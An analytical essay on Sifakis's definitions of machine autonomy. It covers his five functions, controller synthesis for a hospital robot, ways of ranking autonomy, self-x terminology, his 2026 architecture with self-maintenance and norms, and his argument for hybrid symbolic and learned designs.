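Planning starts by discarding Bad and then every state from which the environment alone can force Bad. This rules out state 1, because the robot cannot ensure that it crosses the yard before the forklift comes, though it might. Start can stay, although a path leads from it to Bad, because that path begins with *a*, which the robot can choose not to take. State 2 can stay because from there the environment can at worst cause state 3, which is harmless. This leaves Start, 2, 3 and Target, so the plan begins with *b*. The robot then heads for the ward, and if the door shuts it goes the long way round.

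In general, a plan corresponds to a set of states that meets three conditions: the set excludes Bad, no uncontrollable action leads out of it, and Target stays reachable within it. Control theorists use very similar conditions. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) describes a supervisor, a program that restricts what a machine may do. The supervisor may never disable an uncontrollable event, and the machine must always be able to reach a state that the designers have marked as desirable.

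The condition about Target can remove safe states. Suppose the longer way round is locked. The robot is safe in state 3 but stuck there, so state 3 must be removed. State 2 must then be removed too, because the environment can move the system from 2 to 3. Both actions at Start now lead out of the set. The robot can stay safely at the loading bay, but it has no plan for delivering the package. Because one removal can lead to another, the standard procedure is to keep removing states until no more need to be removed. *Compositional and Abstraction-Based Approach for Synthesis of Edit Functions for Opacity Enforcement* (2019) describes this procedure.

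Checking only one step ahead is not enough. Sifakis discusses safety filters, which block an action if it would lead directly to a dangerous state. Such a filter would let the robot enter the yard, because the yard itself is not Bad. By the time the forklift appears, the robot may have no safe action left.

### Being able to reach the target and being sure to

The rule above keeps Target reachable but doesn't guarantee that the agent will reach it. *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (2017) distinguishes non-blocking systems, which can always reach a desirable state, from live systems, which are guaranteed to keep returning to such states.

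One can calculate which states give a guarantee by working backwards from Target. Maler, Pnueli and Sifakis, in *On the Synthesis of Discrete Controllers for Timed Systems* (1995), treat each command as having a set of possible results, since the environment may interfere. If P is a set of states, its controllable predecessors are the states in which the agent has at least one command whose possible results all lie in P. With δ(q, c) for the possible results of command c in state q, the set of controllable predecessors is

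π(P) = { q : δ(q, c) ⊆ P for some command c }.

To find the states from which the agent can force a visit to a set F, start with the empty set W₀ and compute Wᵢ₊₁ = F ∪ π(Wᵢ) until nothing changes. For the robot, F contains only Target, so W₁ does too. The next round adds state 3, because heading for the ward from there can only lead to Target. The round after that adds state 2, from which the robot either reaches Target or ends up in 3. Start is added last, by way of *b*. State 1 is never added, because crossing the yard can lead to Bad. Since the final set includes Start, the robot can be sure of reaching the ward if, in each state, it uses the command that brought that state into the set. If the set did not include Start, no controller could guarantee this, even with unlimited memory.

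Suppose that someone may also reopen the door, which moves the system from state 3 back to state 2. State 3 can no longer be added to the set, because going to the ward from there might instead lead to state 2, which can't be added without state 3. A person who opened and shut the door at the wrong moments could delay the robot forever. The first method still keeps both states, because neither leads to Bad and Target is reachable from both.

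In 2018 Sifakis required plans to reach Target eventually, but the method he described showed only that the agent could reach it by taking the right actions. In his later paper, he states more clearly that a plan must preserve the goals that always apply, such as avoiding collisions, and keep it possible to achieve goals that the agent completes once, such as reaching a destination. He doesn't require a guarantee for the second kind, because success may depend on how the environment behaves. This seems sensible for cars, since a planner that required guaranteed arrival would never find an acceptable plan.

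### Planning against the clock

Real environments do not wait for the agent to take its turn. Maler and colleagues illustrate this with a pursuit game. A runner needs e₁ seconds to reach a junction, e₂ more to reach either of two bridges, and e₃ to get from the bridge to the end. An opponent has to block one of the bridges within d seconds. The runner wins by finishing in less than c seconds, and has a sure way to win exactly when

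max(d, e₁) + e₂ + e₃ < c.

Suppose the runner takes 10 seconds to reach the junction and 5 for each of the other stretches, and the opponent has 12 seconds to decide which bridge to block. A runner who picks a bridge on arrival might find it blocked. The winning plan is to wait at the junction for 2 seconds, see which bridge the opponent has blocked, and take the other one. This takes 22 seconds in all, so it works for any time limit above 22. Planning therefore includes deciding when to wait as well as what to do.

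With a finite model, an algorithm can compute every plan that meets the goals before the agent starts. The environments of robot cars are too complex for that, and Sifakis says that in such cases there is no theoretical guarantee that a plan even exists. Agents instead look a limited number of steps ahead, and they save time by using rules of thumb and half-finished plans from the repository. The computation needed rises steeply with each extra step. If a chess player had 30 possible moves in every position, looking four moves ahead would mean considering 810,000 sequences, and looking six moves ahead would mean considering 729 million. For simple safety goals, however, looking a few steps ahead from the current state may be enough.

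### Functions and techniques

One of the paper's main conclusions is that "autonomy should be associated with functionality and not with specific techniques". Sifakis was objecting to a debate about self-driving cars that dealt almost entirely with AI and machine learning. Each of his functions is a job with inputs and outputs, and in principle it doesn't matter how the machine does it. In his slides, Sifakis calls the functions "implementation-agnostic".

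A machine can therefore contain a neural network without being autonomous. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs may use the latest learning methods, but it performs only part of one function and leaves the rest to its user. A machine can also perform a function without machine learning, as when a chess program plans by searching through possible moves with hand-written rules. In Sifakis's account, learning is one way an agent adapts, alongside reasoning.

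Harel and colleagues support the claim with two imagined cases. In one, engineers build autonomous systems entirely with conventional programming. In the other, researchers have solved every open problem in machine learning, including accuracy and explanation. Harel and colleagues argue that many of the difficulties would remain in both cases. For example, better learning might help a valet-parking robot notice a child in the back of a car or a pet asleep under it, but somebody would still have to decide what the robot should do next.

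Sifakis does consider some techniques better than others. He and Harel call neural networks the best available technology for perception but doubt that a car should rely on learning for everything, because engineers can't explain or rigorously check what such a system does. In 2026 Sifakis was especially critical of learned planning. He objected that a system trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and penalises bad ones, may accept a small risk of collision in return for a faster journey if its designers treated collisions as just another penalty. He also objected that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning step by step, gets no feedback from a changing environment while it makes the plan. That objection is fair for the prompting method, but an agent loop returns the result of each action to the model. All these objections concern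 how reliably a technique performs a function, not whether it performs it.

The claim is harder to apply when one technique covers several functions at once. Some developers have trained systems that go from sensor data to driving commands in a single step, with no separate module for the environment model or the choice of goals. If functions are what count, such a system could still perform reflection, provided that something inside it tracks the surrounding traffic and what might happen next. But engineers have no separate model to inspect, and Sifakis says they should treat machine-learning components as black boxes. They can check the output of each function in a modular car, but they have to infer which of the five functions a single network performs from its driving or from measurements of its internal activity. The definitions of the functions include no standard for how much evidence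 would be enough.

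## How many functions, and to what degree

A thermostat performs none of Sifakis's five functions and a driverless car performs all of them, so both are easy to classify under his account. Most machines fall in between, and Sifakis is less clear about those. He writes in the 2018 preprint that "an autonomous agent uses at least one of the five functions", and shortly afterwards that a fully autonomous machine performs all five. He doesn't say how many functions a system must perform to be called simply "autonomous", rather than "fully" or "partly" autonomous.

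### One function, all five, or a matter of degree

Taken literally, Sifakis's sentence says that an autonomous system must have at least one of the functions, not that one is enough. He needs only that weaker claim to explain, as he does next, why a thermostat isn't autonomous. On the most generous reading, where one function is enough, a camera that reads number plates at a car park would be autonomous, because turning an image into letters and digits is perception. But the camera hardly achieves a set of goals by its own means, as his definition requires, since it does one job and passes the result on.

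Harel and colleagues take the strict view that autonomous behaviour requires all five functions. They do allow a little intervention, so a car that consults a remote operator once a month might still qualify.

On the third reading, autonomy is a matter of degree. For Sifakis, a system's level of autonomy depends on how far the machine performs each function instead of a person. He draws this as a diagram with five axes, and a system becomes more autonomous as the machine takes over along any of them. In his account, engineers choose the level by weighing risks against benefits. In 2018 he thought partial autonomy was the realistic choice for complex systems in which failures are dangerous, such as cars.

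Sifakis doesn't say which functions each of his five example systems performs, so the table infers this from his descriptions.

| System | Functions the machine seems to perform | One is enough | All five needed | Matter of degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | None |
| Train shuttle | Some planning, for load and comfort | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Low |
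| Chess robot | Goal management and planning, with simple perception and reflection | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Intermediate |
| Soccer robot | All five, if learning to estimate parameters counts as self-adaptation | Autonomous | Autonomous, on the same condition | Full, on the same condition |
| Robot car | All five, if it needs no driver | Autonomous | Autonomous | Full |

The first two readings lead to different conclusions about the shuttle and the chess robot. The third fits Sifakis's text best because it makes sense of both his statements. On this reading, a system with none of the functions is merely automated, one with all five is fully autonomous, and the rest are partly autonomous. But it doesn't settle whether the shuttle counts as autonomous without an added threshold.

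### Ranking two systems

Sifakis says that his model implicitly defines a partial order for comparing the autonomy of agents with identical goals. A partial order is a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked. He doesn't write this one out, but it is fairly easy to reconstruct. Give each system five entries, one each for perception, reflection, goal management, planning and self-adaptation, in that order. An entry is 1 if the machine performs the function and 0 if it does not. System A is then at least as autonomous as system B if

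aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every function i from 1 to 5.

In other words, if the machine performs a function in B, it also performs that function in A. This notation is a reconstruction, not Sifakis's own. It also simplifies his diagram, in which a person and a machine can share a function.

Suppose that two machines spray an orchard, and both have the goals of treating diseased trees, saving chemicals and keeping the spray away from people. Machine A recognises trees, disease and people, keeps a model of what is moving around the orchard, and plans its route. The farmer decides whether treating trees or saving chemicals matters more that day. Machine B recognises the same things and makes that decision itself, but the farmer keeps track of the orchard and plans the route. Neither machine adapts its own goals. Their entries are:

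A = (1, 1, 0, 1, 0)
B = (1, 0, 1, 0, 0)

A has three functions and B has two, but neither ranks above the other because A is ahead on reflection and planning while B is ahead on goal management. A machine with the entries (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) would rank above both. Five yes-or-no entries allow 32 profiles, which form 496 pairs, and the order leaves 285 of those pairs unranked, including A and B.

Adding up the entries puts A ahead of B by three to two. Such totals never contradict the partial order, but they also rank pairs that it leaves open. Ranking those pairs by their totals assumes that every function counts equally, which Sifakis doesn't assume. If goal management counted three times as much as each of the other functions, B would be ahead by four to three.

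The totals also depend on how one divides the work into functions. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) compares several lists of basic functions. Ingrand and Ghallab's list for robots includes acting and monitoring. Endsley, who studied human behaviour, grouped perceiving a situation, understanding it and projecting it into the future under "situational awareness". If perception and reflection counted as one function, A's total would fall to two. B's would be two if perception alone earned the point and one if it didn't.

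The order also compares only systems with identical goals, so a soccer robot and a robot car would not count as equally autonomous even if both had five 1s. In 2026 Sifakis made the goals part of the comparison, which lets him rank two cars that the earlier order could not. He says that a car that can only keep to its lane has limited autonomy, while one that can also overtake and handle intersections has more, provided that it has the means to do so and works reliably.

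Antsaklis, in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, defines autonomy by a system's ability to achieve goals under uncertainty, whatever means it uses, rather than by its functions. On this definition, one could rank the two orchard machines by how well each copes with fog, broken branches and unexpected visitors. This ranking would settle many cases that Sifakis's order leaves open, but like Bent's scale, it would make autonomy partly a measure of skill.

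### Can a system plan without a model?

The five functions rely on one another in both Sifakis's design and Sifakis and Harel's, because goal management and planning use the model that reflection builds from what perception supplies. In *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025), planning starts only when goal management activates it for a particular goal. Sifakis nevertheless calls his five functions "orthogonal" and "independent", and Sifakis and Harel still called theirs mutually independent in 2023.

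Planning in Sifakis's sense seems to require a model. The hospital robot in the earlier example chose the corridor because it worked out that a forklift might hit it in the yard. It could not have done this without a table of states and possible events. It could still follow the instruction "always take the corridor" and reach the ward just as safely, but then a person would have done the planning.

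Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, describes a car that has to decide whether to turn right before another car has passed. The car can't tell which of two positions it is starting from. It should turn if it is in one and drive on if it is in the other, so its beliefs, by which Rakow means its internal picture of the world, don't favour either action. An engineer who knows the starting position can still program a strategy that works. Rakow calls the resulting car automatic because it only follows that strategy. An autonomous car would choose an action because it was the rational one given its beliefs.

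That picture doesn't have to be accurate. In another of Rakow's examples, the car is wrong about both the other car's colour and which colour makes turning a good idea. The two errors cancel out, so the car does as well as it would with correct information. Sifakis asks for a "faithful" model, but for Rakow the model only has to be as close to reality as the car's goals require.

The claim of independence is more plausible if it is about who performs each function. A planner needs a model, but the machine that plans doesn't have to build it. A hospital porter could mark every closed door on a map, and the robot could plan its route from that map. The robot would then score 1 for planning and 0 for reflection. Machine B in the orchard similarly uses the farmer's knowledge of what is going on to choose among goals. If people can fill any gap, all 32 profiles are possible in principle, though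 speed rules some out in practice. A car that updates its decisions ten times a second can't wait for a person to describe the junction, so engineers who automate its planning have to automate its reflection too.

### Autonomic complexity

Two machines can perform the same function under very different conditions, which a yes-or-no entry doesn't show. Sifakis uses the term "autonomic complexity" for the specific difficulty of building an autonomous system, and he breaks it down roughly by function:

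- Perception is harder when signals are ambiguous, noisy or very numerous.
- Reflection is harder when the agent can observe or control only part of its environment.
- Goal management is harder when it takes more work to find a large set of goals that are compatible with one another.
- Planning depends on the model and the type of goal. Staying within a limit is simpler than reaching a destination or getting the best possible result over a period.
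- Self-adaptation is harder when the environment is more uncertain, for example because of changing demand, breakdowns or attacks.

Better sensors help with some of this, but Sifakis and Harel point out that sensors can't remove uncertainty completely. A car might detect every pedestrian on a street and still be unable to predict which will step off the kerb. In their 2023 version, uncertainty makes reflection harder because it limits what a model can predict. They suggest that detailed maps recorded in advance can make reflection easier.

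A robot car faces all of these difficulties. For a chess robot, Sifakis considers only goals and planning relevant, because the positions of the pieces are unambiguous and nothing on the board is hidden. Some software has an even narrower task, such as his example of a video encoder that adapts to a varying load to avoid skipping frames. The encoder has to balance goals under some uncertainty about the load, but it has no physical environment to interpret.

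Engineers can also make the environment easier for a system to handle. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) describes a robot that delivers parcels along pavements and has to detect where the pavement ends. Its operators could make the edges easier to find by restricting the robot to fair weather and to a few streets in one city centre, where the pavements look much the same. But if the city then painted some of the edges bright red to show drivers where they may not stop, the robot might no longer recognise them, although nobody had changed the robot.

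If the environment is easy enough, a function can become trivial or unnecessary, which makes it unclear how to count that function. A chess program that receives its opponent's moves as text from another computer has no images to interpret. If perception counts as missing, the program is less autonomous than a robot that plays the same moves using a camera, and it can never be fully autonomous, however little help it needs. But if unneeded functions count as present, a thermostat scores five out of five, because it doesn't need the functions it lacks.

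Sifakis and Harel call thermostats and lifts automated because neither needs any of the functions, so they seem to count unnecessary functions as missing. This keeps the thermostat from counting as autonomous, but it also means that a system can work without human help, like a lift that runs for a year without anyone touching its controls, and still have no autonomy. Comparing only agents that share an environment as well as goals would be a sensible way to limit the problem. The text-based chess program and the camera robot would then be in separate comparisons, and neither would lose points for lacking a function it didn't need.

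### Self-healing, self-organising and other "self-" terms

Another way to describe autonomy is to list what a system does for itself. Miadowicz, Maldonado Quinto and Felderer (2024), in *Self-X Characterization of Autonomous Systems*, trace many of the terms for these abilities to autonomic computing, which Paul Horn of IBM proposed in 2001. Horn worried that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to manage. He wanted them to look after themselves, as the human nervous system controls breathing without conscious attention. Four abilities became standard for such systems: self-configuration (setting themselves up), self-healing (finding and repairing faults), self-optimisation (improving performance or efficiency) and self-protection (defending against attacks).

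IBM published a design for self-adaptive systems, called MAPE-K, in 2005, according to San Martín, de Camargo and Angulo's *Architectural Conformance Checking for MAPE-K-based Self-Adaptive Systems* (2024). MAPE-K stands for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge. Diemert and Weber explain how engineers use it to divide a system into a managed system, which does the job, and a managing system, which monitors the managed system and changes its settings.

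The parcel robot's operators might want two deliveries an hour. The monitor records what the robot and its surroundings are doing and stores this as shared knowledge. The analyser finds that the robot is making only one delivery an hour and generates other configurations, such as one for wet paving and one for narrow pavements. The planner picks the best one and works out how to switch to it. The executor then makes the change, and the loop continues.

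One such loop can also manage another. San Martín and colleagues describe a robot that drives along a wall but tends to zigzag because its wheels and the floor are imperfect. The first loop adjusts power and steering to keep the robot at the right distance from the wall. The second narrows the zigzag by adjusting the size of those corrections.

The four MAPE-K steps resemble Sifakis's cycle, but a MAPE-K planner changes how a system is configured, whereas Sifakis's planner produces commands that change the environment. A robot could have either planner without the other.

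Sifakis lists eleven "self-" terms, including all four of Horn's standard abilities, and complains that they obscure the debate about what autonomy is. He says that arguments like his about self-organising network programs apply to the other terms too. A server that restarts any program that crashes is self-healing, but it follows a rule as fixed as a thermostat's. Such a property is therefore not enough to make a system autonomous, though autonomous systems may still need it.

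Sifakis uses the prefix "self-" himself. In a July 2019 talk, he listed "self-aware" among terms he considered inadequate on their own, then called his fifth function "self-awareness/adaptation". This is less inconsistent than it looks, because he had already described what information the function uses and what instructions it produces. His complaint is better understood as an objection to listing terms without such descriptions.

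Miadowicz and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center agree that people use the terms loosely, but they try to tidy up the vocabulary instead of abandoning it. Self-optimisation is a major characteristic in one of the schemes they compare, but only one part of adaptability in another. They used a program to extract 184 "self-" terms from 150 papers dated 2005 to 2023. They kept the 34 terms that appeared in at least three papers and removed 13 of those as synonyms or close relatives of others, which left 21, of which self-healing was the most common.

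The program found "self-" terms in 142 of the 150 papers, but this is weak evidence of how most researchers describe autonomy, because the search returned only papers that used "self-x" or a similar general expression in their title, abstract or keywords. An ability's popularity is also weak evidence that an autonomous system needs it. Miadowicz and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they say that the abilities a system needs depend on its setting.

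They disagree with Sifakis more directly about automation. They argue that following rules can be enough to make a system autonomous in a stable, clearly defined environment, so they treat automated systems as a kind of autonomous system. This would presumably include the lift that Sifakis and Harel exclude.

They also hold that an autonomous system can be adaptive but doesn't have to be. Diemert and Weber go further and say that many autonomous systems are not self-adaptive. A parcel robot with a single configuration and no way to adjust its behaviour would be one example. An adaptive thermostat is self-adaptive but only modestly autonomous.

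If autonomy requires all five of Sifakis's functions, he contradicts Diemert and Weber, because the parcel robot lacks the fifth. If autonomy is a matter of degree, they can agree that the robot is partly autonomous. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "adapt". Sifakis's definition of autonomy requires an agent to adapt to changes in its environment, which a robot can do just by planning a way round a parked bicycle, but his fifth function requires it to change its goals or the way it chooses and plans for them. Miadowicz and colleagues accept that autonomous systems need to learn if they are to solve real problems in changing or unknown environments. A robot with one configuration might deliver parcels unaided for months, but somebody may have to reconfigure it once the city paints the kerbs red.

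## Knowledge and self-maintenance in Sifakis's later work

A parcel robot that plans its own route may still depend on someone to charge its battery, update its map and replace a faulty sensor. None of the five functions clearly covers this work. Perception and reflection deal mainly with the robot's surroundings, goal management and planning deal with the delivery, and self-adaptation changes the robot's goals, not its condition. In later papers, Sifakis makes the agent responsible for more of this upkeep, and by September 2026 he considers self-maintenance necessary for full autonomy.

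### What changed between 2020 and 2025

Harel and colleagues kept the five functions but distinguished a system's external environment from its internal one, which includes its processor, batteries and operating system. Their reflection function still modelled only the external environment, and Sifakis and Harel extended the model to both. They also replaced self-adaptation with knowledge management, which updates the agent's store of concepts, goals and parameter values. But in their example the internal environment consists of the car's own speed and acceleration, so the model helps the agent drive the car but not maintain it.

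They also proposed a test called the "replacement game". An agent passes if it takes over a person's job in a large organisation and a human tester can't detect the change. The length of the test would presumably matter. If an agent working as a dispatcher stopped whenever its disk filled up, a tester would notice over a year but might not within an hour.

*A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks*, which Sifakis wrote with engineers from Huawei, made the largest change. It separates reactive behaviour, which responds to events in a telecommunications network, from proactive behaviour, which deals with less urgent threats to the service. For example, a customer's line must keep its delay below 10 milliseconds, and the average has risen from 6 to 9.5 because traffic is growing and the equipment is ageing. The line still meets its requirement, but the agent detects the trend and compares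 three remedies: a different route, a higher priority for this customer, or better hardware. Better hardware would reduce the delay most, but people would have to install it, so the agent chooses a different route, which should cut the delay by more than 3 milliseconds.

The 2025 architecture does not require every agent to behave proactively. Simple network devices have little computing power to spare, so they can leave this to the system that manages them. The architecture also includes rules for legal and ethical conduct and a value system for weighing costs and benefits, so these features were not new in 2026. However, it gives a car's low battery as an example of a problem that needs a person. In 2026 Sifakis used the same problem to explain what an autonomous car must do for itself.

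### Four kinds of knowledge

In the 2026 paper, Sifakis describes an agent by the four kinds of knowledge in its knowledge base, which cover its purpose, the means it has, the limits on its behaviour and what it needs to keep working.

The mission is the agent's overall purpose, which it pursues through goals. Invariant goals, such as avoiding collisions, always apply. Transient goals, such as parking, end once the agent has achieved them. A robot taxi keeps the same mission when it leaves a motorway for a city centre, although many of its goals change.

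Faculties are the means of carrying out the mission. They include capabilities, such as braking power or a driving licence; competencies, such as predicting what other cars will do; aptitudes, such as negotiating; and authority over other agents. A police car and a taxi may be mechanically identical, but only the police car has the authority to stop other vehicles. Faculties cover both what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do. A taxi whose licence expires loses a faculty even though it drives as well as before.

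Integration conditions are the limits set by the agent's surroundings. Physical constraints are limits the agent cannot break, such as a concrete wall across the road, while norms are rules it can break, such as the rule against driving through a red light. Value systems let the agent compare outcomes, for example by weighing a journey's speed against its safety.

Operating conditions are what the agent needs in order to keep working. Sifakis lists four types:

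- Survival: the agent has enough energy, memory and computing power, and stays within limits such as a safe temperature.
- Safety and security: it can detect faults and intrusions, and has protections such as backups.
- Self-fulfilment: it keeps its knowledge and skills up to date. A car with a map several years old should recognise the problem and get a new one.
- Social recognition: other agents accept it as reliable. If a factory robot delivers several packages to the wrong places because of a faulty sensor, it might ask for a diagnostic check and offer to make test deliveries.

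Sifakis says that an operating condition is a prerequisite for pursuing goals, not a goal itself. The distinction is hard to maintain, because he also lists keeping resource use within limits as an invariant goal and charging a battery to 80% as a transient one. The clearest difference may be in how the agent treats a failure. A plan must never violate an invariant goal, whereas a failed operating condition normally triggers the agent's self-maintenance.

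### From a low battery to a new goal

The architecture has three modules, which all use and update the knowledge base. The perception module turns raw data into a description of the outside world and checks it against the knowledge base. The reactive module predicts how the situation could develop, makes a plan, carries out the first action and then starts again with fresh information. The proactive module monitors the agent's own condition.

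Suppose a robot taxi must keep its battery at 15% or more, and the charge falls to 14%, enough for 42 kilometres. The proactive module detects that the condition has failed and produces what Sifakis calls a meta-goal, a set of possible goals that would each restore the condition. In this case, the possible goals are to recharge at station A, recharge at station B, or return to base. The developers may have stored these options in advance, or the module may generate them using rules or machine learning.

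The module then compares the options. The base is 60 kilometres away, so the taxi can't reach it. Station A is a ten-minute drive away but has a 30-minute queue, while station B is 20 minutes away and has no queue. If the value system prioritizes saving time, the module chooses B, which gets the taxi to a charger 20 minutes sooner. If B were open only to buses, a norm would count against it. The module passes "recharge at station B" to the reactive module as a transient goal. The reactive module plans the route and drives there, while still avoiding collisions, and drops the goal once the battery is charged.

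The robot vacuum that Bent rated as moderately autonomous also returns to its charger when its battery runs low, but it has less choice because it has only one charger. Its meta-goal contains one item, so the choice amounts to a fixed rule, much like a thermostat's. The vacuum may still have to plan a route around the furniture.

Sifakis's Communicator, an agent that exchanges messages with other agents, shows that an agent doesn't need a body to maintain itself. At least 10% of its buffer, the memory that holds messages, must stay free. When free space falls below that level, the Communicator considers deleting old messages, enlarging the buffer or asking other agents to send less. No more memory is available to enlarge the buffer. The Communicator chooses to delete messages, and its reactive module removes the oldest ones.

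This example also shows how upkeep can conflict with an agent's mission. The Communicator's purpose is to exchange information reliably, and the oldest message in the buffer might be an urgent request that nobody has answered. In that case, asking the others to slow down would be better than deleting the message. A program that always deletes the oldest message keeps its buffer clear just as well, but it can't take into account whether that message is urgent.

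### Where the five functions went

Sifakis doesn't say how the modules correspond to his earlier list. The matches in the table are inferences from his descriptions and from the 2025 architecture, where parts of the reactive behaviour still had the names of the first four functions.

| Function in 2018 | Place in 2026 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Perception module | More emphasis on checking new information for consistency |
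| Reflection | Reactive module | Predictions take norms and values into account; the knowledge base also records the agent's own condition |
| Goal management | Reactive and proactive modules | The proactive module chooses goals that concern the agent's upkeep |
| Planning | Reactive module | Plans take norms and values into account |
| Self-adaptation | Divided between the reactive and proactive modules | The agent's own condition can now trigger a new goal |

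Self-adaptation, as described in 2018, has the least exact match in the 2026 account. It could add a goal in response to an exceptional event in the environment, such as a landslide on the road. In the 2026 account, the reactive module deals with the landslide, the proactive module deals with a failing battery, and learning new skills comes under self-fulfilment.

The new module also brings back an idea that Sifakis had criticised. In 2018 he objected to "self-healing" and similar terms from autonomic computing, but in 2026 he calls the field's aims "closely related" to the work of his proactive module. *Paradigms of Computational Agency* (2021) groups autonomic computing with approaches that build agency on a model of a "self".

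Sifakis can defend the change by pointing out that he now specifies what the module monitors and produces. But his earlier objection still applies, because a system can maintain itself by following fixed rules. Self-maintenance is therefore not enough for autonomy, although it might be necessary.

### Norms that an agent can break

Sifakis compares his architecture with the belief-desire-intention model, a well-established design in which an agent commits to plans based on its beliefs and goals. He says that norms are not central to the standard model, though he acknowledges that other researchers have added them. In his own architecture, norms and values are part of the knowledge that the agent uses for every decision.

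Representing a norm doesn't mean always obeying it. A car waiting at a red light with an ambulance stuck behind it might edge over the stop line to let the ambulance pass. The car still represents the action as prohibited but gives priority to something else. Sifakis writes the condition for a knowing violation as

does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, ¬may(x, a)).

This means that agent x performs action a even though its knowledge base records that x may not. If the car crosses the line because its camera missed the light, only the first part is true. "Knows" refers only to what the knowledge base contains, which may be wrong.

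Developers could instead install a device that cuts the motor at every red light. Sifakis says that a car stopped in this way has not shown that it recognises the prohibition. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) makes a similar distinction between norm-unaware agents, which may need outside enforcement, and norm-aware agents, which can weigh their goals against the penalty and the chance of enforcement. Value-aware agents, its third category, can also help create and revise norms. Sifakis's agent is norm-aware, but having a value system doesn't make it value-aware in this sense, because it may use its values only to compare outcomes.

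It is less clear why autonomy should require norms. A probe exploring the seabed alone may have no traffic laws to follow and no other agents to consider, so its list of norms could be empty. It would be odd to call the probe less autonomous for that reason. Norms matter more when a machine replaces a person whose job included following rules and knowing when to make an exception.

### Does a ten-minute job require self-maintenance?

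Sifakis gives two reasons for including self-maintenance. He calls it essential to an agent's autonomy, because the agent must attend to its own needs as well as respond to the outside world. He also says that reactive behaviour is enough for simple tasks, but that agents need proactive behaviour to work reliably "over the long term". The second reason makes self-maintenance seem more like a condition for long-term reliability than a part of autonomy.

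A ship's crew might launch a rescue drone when someone falls overboard. The drone recognises the swimmer among the waves, models the wind and current, and decides whether to search further or drop its only lifebuoy. It plans its approach and changes its priorities when a second swimmer appears. After ten minutes it has done the job perfectly, and it lands on the water and shuts down. Nothing on board monitors its battery, which would have lasted an hour.

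The drone is fully autonomous by the 2018 account because it performs all five functions, but not by the 2026 account, because it has no proactive module. Adding one would not have changed this flight, since the battery never ran low. The crew charged and inspected the drone beforehand but had no part in its decisions during the search. Similarly, a racing driver depends on a pit crew for fuel and tyres but still controls the car.

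A short task can still require self-maintenance. If a wave damages the battery in the fourth minute, a drone that monitors its condition could drop the lifebuoy early, while one that doesn't might fall into the sea with the lifebuoy still attached. Self-maintenance matters if the drone's condition can change during the task in a way that affects its decisions, however long the task lasts.

The answer also depends on which job the machine has taken over. The drone does the whole job of finding and helping one swimmer, but if the job is to provide a rescue service all summer, the crew still does part of it, and a drone that could recharge and inspect itself would be more autonomous. Self-maintenance is therefore best understood as another function that a machine can take over from people, not as a condition that every autonomous system must meet. This fits Sifakis's earlier view of autonomy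 as a matter of degree, and it means that the simple network devices can count as autonomous even though they leave their upkeep to another system.

### The case for symbolic components

In the 2026 paper, Sifakis argues that developers should combine machine learning with symbolic AI, which stores knowledge as explicit statements and reasons from them by rules. Learning from examples works well for perception, because nobody can write down every way a pedestrian might look. He thinks decisions about goals and norms need knowledge that a system can check for contradictions and use to draw conclusions. Sifakis and Harel had already recommended such a "hybrid design". They argued that conventional models can't handle the real world's complexity, and that nobody can adequately explain a system that learns everything from examples.

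Reliability is a large part of the argument. Sifakis says that safety-critical systems need failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in more than 11,000 years of continuous operation, and that AI components can't guarantee this on their own. He also shows how small errors add up. If a task has ten steps and each succeeds nine times out of ten, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

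The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the system doesn't detect or correct errors. He acknowledges that checks and retries would help, and they can help a great deal. If the system detected every failure and retried the failed step once with the same chance of success, each step would succeed 99% of the time and the whole task about 90% of the time. So the example supports adding checks, but it doesn't show that the component doing the work must be symbolic.

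Symbolic methods also have problems. Sifakis imagines a customer who asks a phone company to check whether a video ringtone service is active, switch it on if necessary and set a particular ringtone. A system that searches by similarity of meaning may find text about ringtones without finding this customer's record. One that searches a structured store of facts can find the exact record, but only with a query that already specifies what to look for. Sifakis says combining the methods doesn't fully solve the problem of deciding what is relevant.

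Sifakis has a low opinion of current agents. His examples of what they can do are booking a restaurant table and summarising a document, and he calls prediction and planning their "Achilles' heel". He leaves out agents like Codex, which can take hundreds of steps while working on a software project. He also repeats a prediction by Gartner, a market research company, that more than 40% of projects using AI agents will be cancelled by the end of 2027. Gartner's reasons are cost, unclear business value and poor risk controls, so the prediction is weak evidence about the functions the agents perform. He dismisses the hope that reasoning will emerge from ever larger models as a "technically unfounded gamble", but his only reference for this is a personal communication. His argument about reliability in power grids and traffic is stronger, because an agent can be good at writing software without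 coming near the failure rate he requires.

### Can a learned system count?

Sifakis's own 2018 account offers an obvious reply, since it defines autonomy by functions rather than techniques. If a trained network perceives, predicts, chooses goals, plans and maintains itself, its lack of symbolic rules shouldn't count against it. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* even allows an agent to be a single AI system with no separate parts. In 2026 Sifakis still says that his architecture doesn't prescribe any particular implementation.

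*Leveraging AI Agents for Autonomous Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which Sifakis co-authored, applies the network architecture to a mobile base station. The agent chooses how densely to pack data into a radio signal. Denser packing is faster but causes more errors. An LLM converts an instruction such as "prioritize reliability" into numerical weights for errors, speed and delay. A neural network uses the weights to choose among 28 settings, and fixed rules can override its choice when errors rise above a limit.

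In laboratory tests with two phones, the agent raised the average speed from 308.4 to 320.7 megabits per second compared with a standard method. In a test that prioritized reliability, it cut the share of faulty data blocks from 0.059% to 0.009%. When Wu and colleagues removed the network that forecasts errors, the agent did worse than the standard method in both tests. This suggests that the network had learned to make useful predictions, at least in the steady radio conditions of the laboratory.

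The experiment only partly supports the reply. The LLM fills the module that Wu and colleagues call self-awareness, but the process that uses it starts with a user's instruction, so it does little of the self-monitoring that Sifakis later required. The agent also sends the chosen setting to the base station without a separate planning step. Because fixed rules limit its choices, the agent is itself a hybrid of the kind Sifakis recommends.

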